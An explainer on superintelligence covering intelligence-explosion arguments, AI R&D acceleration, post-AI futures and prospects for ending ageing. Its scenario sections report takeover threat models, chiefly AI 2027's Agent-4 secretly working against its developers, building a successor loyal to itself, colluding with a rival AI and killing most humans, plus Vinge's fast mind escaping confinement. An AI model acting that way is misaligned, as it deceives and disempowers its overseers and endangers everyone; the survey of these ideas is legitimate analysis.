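# The long-run consequences of superhuman AI: indefinite lifespans and humanity's loss of its central place

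## What is superintelligence, and why is it expected to change so much?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking. Writers and scientists have speculated about it since the nineteenth century. It has recently become a practical matter because many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build human-level machines within about a decade. There is no obvious reason for progress to stop at that level. Intelligence made possible most of what humans have and other animals lack, from medicine to government, so a much greater intelligence might transform those things.

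### The basic terms

The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The definition requires breadth, so AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not qualify even though it far surpasses any biologist at that task.

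Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The line between AGI and superintelligence is vague, but *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, proposes a sharper one. It places AGI at roughly the level of the median person. A superintelligence, by its definition, must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so in a tenth of the time or less. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, so they can't build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

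An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that its capabilities grow faster and faster. The singularity is the point at which superhuman intelligence changes the world so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Some people use the two terms interchangeably, though the singularity refers to the technology's effect on the world rather than the process of improving it.

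Aligned AI is AI that reliably pursues what its makers or humanity intend. Capability does not guarantee alignment, because a system can be very good at reaching goals that nobody wanted it to have. Technological maturity means having nearly every capability that physics allows. Writers on the far future often assume it so that they can reason from physical limits and rely less on guesses about particular inventions.

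### From Butler to Vinge

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published the idea less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which The Press of Christchurch printed in June 1863 under the name "Cellarius", treats machinery as a new kingdom of life that had advanced from the lever to the great steamship in a fraction of the time animals took to change. Butler argued that people were breeding their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. He expected humans to end up like horses and dogs, well fed and perhaps happier than in the wild, because the machines would still need them for repairs and reproduction. He called for the destruction of every machine and added that if this was impossible, humanity's servitude had already begun. The letter is half joking and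 doesn't explain how a machine might think, but its picture of humans as a domesticated species has lasted.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, proposed machines that learn from experience much as a child does. He expected that once such a method started to work, it would overtake human powers before long. The machines would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He therefore thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

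The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of a feedback loop. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good thought that people would then no longer need to work, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. The important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, an early statement of the alignment problem. In the more famous *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

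Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, argued that superhuman intelligence would limit how far people could predict the future. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) compares the arrival of superhuman minds to the rise of humans among the animals. Humans can test solutions in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them through survival and death. Vinge argued that minds running such tests far faster still would bring changes that humans could not foresee. He thought this was why novelists who tried to extrapolate honestly now met what he called an opaque wall across the future. He wrote that superhuman intelligence might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

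### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good's 1965 argument takes only a few lines, and some of what it needs goes unstated. Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a machine better than itself, and that machine a better one again.
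4. The machines, or the people using them, would actually do this.
5. The improvements would be large enough, and come quickly enough, to build on one another.

If all five hold, an intelligence explosion follows and human intelligence falls far behind.

Vinge took seriously two objections to the first premise, from the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose. Searle questioned whether a computer could really understand anything, but a machine that surpassed every human without understanding would still meet Good's definition. Penrose's objection is stronger, because he held that human mathematical insight goes beyond what any computer can do, but AI's recent proofs of long-open conjectures count against his view.

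Few people dispute the second premise as stated, but it is narrower than it looks, because making a better AI today takes chips, electricity and experiments as well as intelligence.

The third has a gap. If humans designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than any human, then it can design something better than itself. But the definition of ultraintelligence doesn't ensure that the next round will succeed, because that requires the second machine's extra intelligence to bring enough extra design skill to improve on a harder starting point.

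Good (1962) himself raised a doubt about the fourth premise, suggesting that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. In modern terms, an AI that builds a successor faces its own alignment problem, since the successor may not share its goals. People might also decide to stop building better machines, but Vinge thought laws against building them would fail because each advance brings such a large military and economic advantage that a ban only lets someone else get there first.

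Most of the current disagreement concerns the fifth premise. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of researchers how likely it was that machines able to do most human jobs would be followed within two years, or within thirty, by machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The 29 respondents drawn from the most-cited AI researchers gave lower estimates of 5% and 50%. Many experts accepted that superintelligence would come but doubted that it would come suddenly.

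### Why there is room above the human mind

The physical case does not depend on an explosion. It rests on limits that apply to brains and not to computers.

Speed is the simplest advantage a machine mind could have over a human one. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs billions of cycles, a ratio of some ten million. This overstates the machine's advantage, because a brain has around 86 billion neurons working in parallel and one firing is not equivalent to one cycle. But faster hardware can speed up a program, and nothing comparable can be done for a brain. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds. Vinge used a mind of that speed to argue that nobody could keep it confined for long, since it would have years to plan between one sentence from its guards and the next.

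Speed alone might not produce better thinking. Vinge called acceleration by itself "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Better thinking probably requires a different or larger structure. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but a computer can fill a warehouse, and its working memory can grow with its size.

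The ability to copy digital minds may matter most. Training a surgeon takes decades, and the skill dies with the surgeon. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital mind can be copied exactly, including its memories, so one trained specialist can be turned into a million as soon as there are enough computers to run them. The copies can also pool what they learn directly, by averaging the changes each makes to its own network. In 1962, Good noted that machines joined in this way would have an advantage over human committees, which have to communicate through speech, a slower method.

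Engineers can also edit an AI system in ways that neurosurgeons cannot edit a brain. They can read and change every number in it, test the changed version, and restore the old one if the change does harm.

Brains also have some advantages over machines. Genewein and colleagues concede that analogue computation could in principle use less energy. They also report the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication is partly an advantage for humans, because people who can exchange so little have to form deep, compressed models of the world, which machines with fast connections may never need to develop. Training on human writing seems to have given machines many of these abstractions anyway, though it is unclear whether it has given them enough.

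### The argument from diminishing returns

The main counterargument is that machines can surpass human intelligence without setting off an explosion. In most fields the easy discoveries come first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If research on intelligence follows the same pattern, each generation of machines faces a harder problem than the last and may need all its added ability just to maintain the same pace of progress.

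The growth of AI ability depends on how much each generation adds and how long it takes. If each generation adds half as much ability as the one before, the gains are 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2, however many generations follow. If the gains instead stay equal but each generation takes half as long as the one before, and the first takes one year, then infinitely many generations would fit within two years.

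In the general version, ability, *x*, grows at a rate of *k* times *x* to the power *p*. When *p* is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. When *p* equals 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. When *p* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means the doubling times shrink and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. (With *p* = 2 and a starting level of *x*₀, this takes a time of 1/(*kx*₀).) No physical quantity reaches infinity, because shortages and natural limits bend the curve into an S. Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, a leading critic of the singularity idea.

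Diminishing returns do not rule out an intelligence explosion. Chips kept improving for decades, even as each doubling became harder, because the industry kept adding researchers. AI researchers could be copied, which would increase their number far faster than universities can train people. The long-run outcome then depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of making discoveries. Both grow exponentially, so even a small difference between their rates is decisive over time, though it is hard to measure at the start. The outcome also depends on where the S-curve flattens. AI that levels off just above human ability would be like a group of very good colleagues, while AI that levels off a thousand times higher would look like an explosion to people living through it.

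### Where AI stands in December 2026

Good's feedback loop has begun, though it still involves people. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, according to passages from the report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. METR foresaw no major bottleneck in the following twelve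 months, though with little confidence. The central estimate calls for caution because the benchmarks cover work that is easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Current AI systems are superhuman at many tasks, but Genewein and colleagues judge them not general enough to count as AGI. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year and investment in hardware about 2.5 times, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year. Together, these trends increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would mean a factor of ten billion, enough to run ten billion copies of today's AI for every one running now, which is more copies than there are people. This is an extrapolation, and Genewein and colleagues say the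 trends could well hit limits by the end of this decade.

### Two predictions

People who write about superintelligence often describe two consequences. One is that people would stop dying of old age. The other is that humans would no longer be the leading intelligence on Earth and might lose control of their own future. Vinge's essay describes both, and many later writers treat them as going together.

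Indefinite lifespans and the loss of humanity's central place could each happen without the other. Scientists might end ageing through decades of ordinary research, or with narrow tools like AlphaFold, while humans still run the world. Humanity would lose its central place if machines did better than people at the work that gives people influence, and that could happen while people still die at eighty. Ageing might prove harder to cure than expected, trials on living bodies might take decades however clever the experimenter, or whoever controls the machines might use them for something else. Genewein and colleagues list a cure for ageing among the feats that even a superintelligence isn't guaranteed to achieve.

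## What might civilisation look like after superintelligence?

Both predictions usually appear in broader accounts of a future civilisation. These accounts include forecasts with specific dates, economic models and stories, and they differ widely on how well people would fare.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, described the widest range of outcomes, twelve in all, in *Life 3.0* (2017). He assumed that thinking can run on any suitable hardware and that machines may one day surpass people at it. In three of his scenarios nobody builds a superintelligence, because humanity destroys itself first, a surveillance state forbids the research, or people return to a pre-industrial way of life. In two more, humans die out: "conquerors" get rid of them, while "descendants" replace them so gently that people see the machines as worthy children. In two others, a "zookeeper" AI keeps a few humans much as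 people keep rare animals, and an "enslaved god" obeys whoever has confined it.

Humans fare better in the other five scenarios. A "benevolent dictator" AI governs openly, a "protector god" governs in secret so that people feel in charge, and a "gatekeeper" only stops anyone from building a rival. In the "libertarian utopia", people and machines trade under strict property rights, while the "egalitarian utopia" abolishes property and gives everyone an income.

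Tegmark found problems even in the pleasant scenarios. Under the benevolent dictator there is no disease, poverty or crime, and each region of the Earth has its own way of life, but people can no longer shape their collective future and some find their lives hollow. The catalogue's weakness is that it mostly describes outcomes and gives much less reason to think that history would lead to any particular one, or that it would last.

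### Merging with the machines

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, expects humans to keep up with machines by merging with them. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He assumes that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing exponentially even when one kind of hardware reaches its limits. He expects that in the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the layer that does most abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud. People would then do part of their thinking on those computers, which by 2045 would have multiplied their intelligence about a millionfold.

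Kurzweil's timetable for AI looked extreme in 2005 but no longer does. His proposed link between AI and the brain is much more doubtful. Today's implants require surgery and have at most a few thousand electrodes, while the brain has 86 billion neurons. Nobody has built anything like the robots he described.

Even a perfect link between brains and computers might not keep humans in charge. If the artificial part of a mind is a million times more capable than the biological part, the biological part does about 0.0001% of the thinking, and it is unclear in what sense the original person still directs the whole. Kurzweil replies that a person is a pattern that survives gradual replacement. The artificial part would also run on computers that somebody owns. He expects these to become so cheap that everyone has access, as happened with mobile phones, but their owners could still switch off part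 of a person's mind.

### An economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a future in which humans remain separate from whole brain emulations, or "ems", which are working computer models of particular people's brains. Hanson assumes that engineers can make ems before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, and that governments do little to restrict them. He then applies ordinary economics to workers that employers can copy. Most ems would be copies of perhaps a thousand or fewer exceptionally productive people. They would typically run about a thousand times faster than a human brain and live in a few dense cities, and their economy would double roughly every month.

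Free copying would drive wages down to the cost of running a copy. Suppose a million ems do skilled work that pays $100,000 a year, and the computer time for each costs $10,000. Each additional copy would make a profit of about $90,000 a year, so the number of copies would grow. Suppose also that pay halves each time the number of workers quadruples, because the supply of land and equipment stays the same. Four million ems would then earn $50,000 each, and 16 million would earn $25,000. At 100 million, the wage would equal the $10,000 running cost, and making another copy would no longer be profitable.

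If computer time later becomes ten times cheaper, the same process continues until 10 billion ems earn $1,000 each. An em can't hold out for more, because employers need only find one equally good worker who will accept subsistence pay and copy it. Investment in new equipment would raise demand for workers, but the supply of copies would rise to match it.

Humans who live on wages would lose their income at the first stage, since a person who needs $30,000 a year for food and housing can't live on a wage of $10,000. But if half of the economy's output goes to workers and half to the owners of land and equipment, total output would have risen from $200 billion to $2 trillion a year, and the owners' income would have risen tenfold with it. Someone who used to receive $20,000 a year from shares in this economy would now receive $200,000, while people with no shares, land or pension would depend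 on charity or the state.

Hanson therefore expects humans to retire and live off their capital. This works only if the ems keep respecting human property. Humans would be few, slow and useless as workers or soldiers, so they couldn't defend their property by force or by threatening to strike. Hanson argues that ems would use the same laws and markets to deal with one another, and that robbing one group of owners would make everyone else's property less safe. Similarly, rich societies rarely rob their pensioners, even though pensioners couldn't fight back.

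Property law may not protect humans from superintelligent machines. European settlers in North America and Australia had well-functioning property law among themselves and still took the land of the people already there. Tegmark adds that much cleverer machines might not need to break the law, because they could persuade people to sign their property away. Legal protection would also have to last a very long time for ems (emulated human minds), because at a thousand times human speed they would live through about 83 years during one month of a human's retirement.

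Hanson's assumption that brain emulations ("ems") would arrive before other human-level AI now looks unlikely. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but are nowhere near emulating a human one, while AI trained on data already does a great deal of skilled work. His argument about wages still applies, because employers can copy trained AI just as easily. But ems would start out with human feelings and some sympathy for their relatives, while trained AI might have neither.

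### Who controls the first superintelligence

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company uses AI to write its code and then to do its research. By autumn 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is far better than any human at AI research. Staff then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

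The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor makes itself indispensable to the economy and the armed forces, and reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030, when robots can run industry without human help, the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and brings in outside researchers, who build models that must reason in plain English. These models lead to a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. People become rich and begin to settle the solar system, but a handful of people hold more power than any government in history.

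The happier ending requires researchers to solve alignment within months, under great pressure, and the scenario does not present it as a plan to follow. The forecast dates have also changed. Kokotajlo's middle estimate was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, and around the turn of 2026 his group's new forecast, the AI Futures Model, put fully automated coding around the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. METR's more recent estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed suggests earlier dates. The argument depends more on the order of events than on the year, though a slower version would give the committee more time to notice a problem.

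### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research institute Forethought, argue that not everything depends on alignment. They say that even well-aligned AI would compress a century of technological progress into ten years or less, bringing many dangerous decisions in quick succession.

The argument compares the growth of human research effort, about 4% a year, with the growth of the research effort AI could supply, at least 25-fold a year. AI's rate is so high because the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. While AI contributes little, its growth hardly affects total research effort, but once its contribution matches the human one, its growth determines the total.

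MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. The estimate allows for discoveries becoming harder and for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative case, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches humans, even though training runs stop getting larger and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement.

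One thought experiment runs the twentieth century ten times faster, starting in 1925. The first Moon landing comes in 1929, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. People still think at normal speed, so it is as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

If robots could also replace manual workers, factories could build more factories without human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output might then double every few years, or even every few months. There is plenty of energy for this, since humanity now uses only about 0.01% as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight.

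More thinking may not produce this much physical progress, because experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and name drug development among the slower fields, but argue that rapid progress in mathematics, software and simulation could bring the average across fields to a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. They may be right, but the decade they describe could then pass without a cure for ageing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about biology.

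The political argument depends less on rapid AI progress. Even a dictator now relies on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and an army and civil service made of obedient machines would remove that check. Rulers could also store the machines' values and copy them without change. The result could be lock-in, where values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. The happier ending of *AI 2027* comes close to this, since its AI is aligned with a committee that nobody can remove.

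### What separates the good pictures from the bad

These futures differ mainly in whether one power rules or many do, who owns the machines, whether the machines' goals fit human ones, and whether anyone can freely copy digital minds. Not every author discusses all four, so some entries below are inferences from the rest of the author's account.

| Account | One power or many? | Who owns the machines? | Do their goals fit ours? | Free copying? | How people fare |
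|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Many | Nearly everyone, as prices fall | Yes, because people merge with them | Yes, including backups of people | Very well |
| Hanson | Many | Investors, including retired humans | Partly, since ems have human minds | Yes | Owners well, others badly |
| Tegmark: libertarian utopia | Many | The machines own themselves | Partly | Yes, for those who can pay | Rich but insecure |
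| Tegmark: benevolent dictator | One AI | Nobody | Mostly | Only if the AI allows it | Comfortable, without power |
| Tegmark: enslaved god | One group of humans | That group | It obeys its owners | The owners decide | Depends on the owners |
| Tegmark: conquerors | One AI or several | Nobody | No | Yes, by the AIs | Extinct |
| *AI 2027*: race | Two AIs that cooperate | Companies and states, in name only | No | Yes, by the AIs | Nearly all killed |
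| *AI 2027*: slowdown | A small committee | Companies under the committee | Yes, or at least the committee's | The committee decides | Rich, but dependent |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Undecided, with a risk of one | Undecided | Uncertain | Likely, with no settled rules | Depends on early decisions |

The machines' level of intelligence is a poor guide to how people fare in these futures. Both endings of *AI 2027* have vastly superhuman machines, but people die in one and prosper in the other because the machines have different goals. Tegmark's conquerors need not be smarter than his benevolent dictator. In his enslaved god scenario, the same machine could produce a paradise or a tyranny, depending on its owners. Hanson's ems are in most ways no smarter than the people they came from, yet they put every human out of work because employers can copy them.

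If many powers compete, no tyrant can lock in his own values, but nobody can stop competition from pushing wages down. A national minimum wage for ems, or a limit on copying them, would only move the work to another country. A single world power could enforce such a rule everywhere, but nothing could force that power to behave well. Good outcomes therefore need machines whose goals fit ours, and either widely shared ownership or a ruler that happens to be kind.

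Intelligence still affects how much is at stake. A machine with bad goals and modest abilities is a nuisance, but only a very capable one could take power from everyone.

### How far a civilisation could spread

In several of these accounts civilisation eventually leaves the Earth, but physics limits how far it could go. Nothing travels faster than light, and the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Light sent today would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, because the space ahead of it grows faster than the light can cross it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), put that distance at about 16.5 billion light years. The region within it contains some 20 billion galaxies, about 5% of those in the observable universe.

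The reachable region is slowly shrinking. On a map that expands along with the universe, its edge moves inwards by about one light year each year. A small percentage change in a sphere's radius changes its volume by three times that percentage, so the region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume annually, or three or four galaxies. A delay of a thousand years would shrink the region by less than one part in five million.

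Spacecraft could not reach as far as light can. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach only about a thirty-fifth as many galaxies as probes launched at 99% of it. The difference is so large partly because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. All these figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating as it does now. Some recent galaxy surveys contain hints that it may not, in which case the limit would be further away.

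Distance would also make a single government hard to maintain. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a ruler at one edge would wait about 200,000 years for a reply from the other. A civilisation of that size could stay united only if its members shared the same values and never changed them. Machines that copy themselves exactly might manage this, so some writers think the values that prevail on Earth at the start could spread very widely.

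### The sceptics' case

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, or even possible. Experimental evidence supports this caution. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The added detail made the story easier to believe, and the second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

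*AI 2027* has dozens of specific details. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of happening exactly as told. The same applies to Kurzweil's timetable, which is just as detailed but much more optimistic.

This is a good reason to give any one scenario a low probability, but it has little bearing on how likely the general kind of outcome is. There are many ways for humans to lose control of AI, or to keep it, and *AI 2027* describes one of each. Working through the details is still useful for checking whether a future makes sense. Hanson's calculation, for example, shows that one can't assume both free copying and high wages unless something limits the copying.

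Questions about AI's future can also be criticised for giving too little detail. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about human extinction, and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when.

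### What AI researchers expect

That survey is part of a series by AI Impacts, a research group in California. The newest round dates from December 2024 but was published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the surveyed researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

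The mean is higher because some estimates are very high. A quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The essayist Richard Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything.

The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this may reflect only a small change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and Portfolio reports that 51% of the 2024 respondents gave 10% or more. If a few more of them had answered 5%, the median would have been below 10%.

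The question also combines outcomes that the table above lists separately. Tegmark's conquerors and his zookeeper would both count as catastrophes, and respondents could reasonably disagree about whether the benevolent dictator would.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues, and about a tenth replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives fairly strong evidence, from the 2023 round, that the respondents were not mainly people worried about AI. That round's invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median forecast, 5%, as everyone else. AI Impacts still describes the forecasts as rough estimates.

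The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Some of those people are more worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with twelve current and former employees. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, so they don't represent company staff in general.

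Many researchers have high hopes as well as these fears. In 2023, 68% thought machines that outperform humans at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A small poll from October 2026 suggests something similar. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI's long-run effect on humanity, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected it to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. With so few respondents, these figures could be off by ten percentage points even if the sample were random.

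Opinion was similar in 2012 and 2013, when experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom gave, on average, a 52% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be good or extremely good. The average was 60% among the most-cited AI researchers and 41% among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI.

Expected dates have changed much more. Portfolio reports that in 2016 researchers thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and that by the 2024 round the date was 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 56-year gap suggests most respondents have no settled view.

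Experts have also underestimated AI's progress in at least one important case. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A year later, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

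## Could superintelligence end ageing, and how fast?

Medicine could advance by a century in a decade and still leave people dying at roughly the same ages, because ageing is harder to treat than any single disease. The effect of ageing is clearest in the annual death rate, the chance that a person alive at the start of a year dies during it. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that this rate rises by a constant percentage with each year of adult life. It doubles about every eight years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, so a person of 80 is roughly 30 times as likely to die within the year as a person of 40. Some records show a slower rise after 80, though data errors may explain part of that.

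### What halving the death rate would achieve

*A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits Gompertz's law to the deaths of American men between 2010 and 2019. At age *t*, the death rate is about *α* × exp(*βt*), where *α* is 0.000058 and *β* is 0.085. This gives 0.17% a year at 40, 1.5% at 65 and 5.2% at 80. The death rate doubles every ln(2)/*β* years, which is just over eight years.

Halving death rates at every age would give each person the death rate of someone eight years younger, so it would add only about eight years to the average life. Each further halving would add another eight, so adding 75 years would take about 9.4 halvings (75 ÷ 8), or a 660-fold cut in death rates. Curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age would add little more than three years.

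Slowing the rate of ageing, *β* in the formula, lengthens life far more. If American men's death rates doubled every 16 years, starting from the same level, their average lifespan under the formula would rise from 79 years to about 142. The benefit depends heavily on when treatment begins. A man whose ageing slowed by half from age 40 would live to about 105 on average, while one who began treatment at 65 would gain only about eight years. People who are already old would need treatments that reverse ageing to gain much more. If death rates stopped rising with age, people could live for many centuries.

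### Damage or lost information

Gompertz's law describes the result of ageing but not its cause. Biologists usually describe ageing as a gradual build-up of molecular damage. According to *The effect of disease burden on the speed of aging*, this build-up leads to muscle loss, weaker immunity, inflammation throughout the body and degenerative disease. Some cells die and the body fails to replace them. Others become senescent, which means they stop working properly but stay alive. These cells also release signals that inflame the cells around them, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*.

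In a statement in Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*, Harvard geneticist David Sinclair attributes ageing largely to the loss of "epigenetic" information and not to irreversible damage. This information includes chemical marks on DNA that help determine which genes are active, so that a nerve cell behaves differently from a skin cell even though nearly every cell in the body carries the same DNA. If Sinclair is right, one kind of treatment might rejuvenate many types of cell. If damage matters more, each kind of damage will probably need its own repair.

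Nothing in physics requires death rates to rise with age. *Hacking Aging* notes that in some species they stay constant for long periods or even fall. Changing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, but no single change has added more than about 50% to a mouse's, so the gains may well be smaller in longer-lived animals.

The human rate of ageing has also been very stable. *The long lives of primates and the 'invariant rate of ageing' hypothesis* (Colchero et al., 2021) compared 39 datasets on humans and other primates. Among closely related species, the rate of ageing varied far less than deaths before adulthood or deaths unrelated to age. Colchero and colleagues infer that biology limits how much the human rate can slow. But they studied natural differences between populations, not treatments designed to change the rate. Their results are therefore good evidence that better living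 conditions won't slow ageing, but weaker evidence that nothing can slow it.

### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast that AI could overcome this problem quickly comes from Amodei (2024), Anthropic's chief executive and a former biology researcher. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would act as a "virtual biologist", choosing and designing experiments and carrying them out through laboratory robots or human assistants, as well as analysing the data.

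Amodei then argues that progress in biology depends on a small number of big discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or altering living systems. These come about once a year and account for perhaps more than half of all progress. More talent should speed them up, because the same few researchers make many of them, often years after they became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue them in parallel. Amodei guesses that AI could speed up the rate of discovery at least tenfold, bringing 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

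Amodei extrapolates his lifespan forecast from the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75. He calls it "on trend" for another century's worth of progress to double it again, to 150. He adds that drugs have already lengthened the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%.

His later statements are more conditional. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that he told an audience at Davos that a doubling of lifespan in five to ten years was "not at all crazy" if one believes it would otherwise take a century. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls a great increase in lifespan possible and lists it among changes that could come too fast for society to handle well. His example of biology going wrong is that attempts to raise human intelligence might make people less stable or hungrier for power, and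 he gives no comparable example for longer lives.

### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei names five things that would limit even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, such as the time cells take to grow; a possible lack of good data; systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict; constraints imposed by people, such as the rules for clinical trials; and the laws of physics. Because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, he doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a year. But he expects it to get around many of these obstacles in time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

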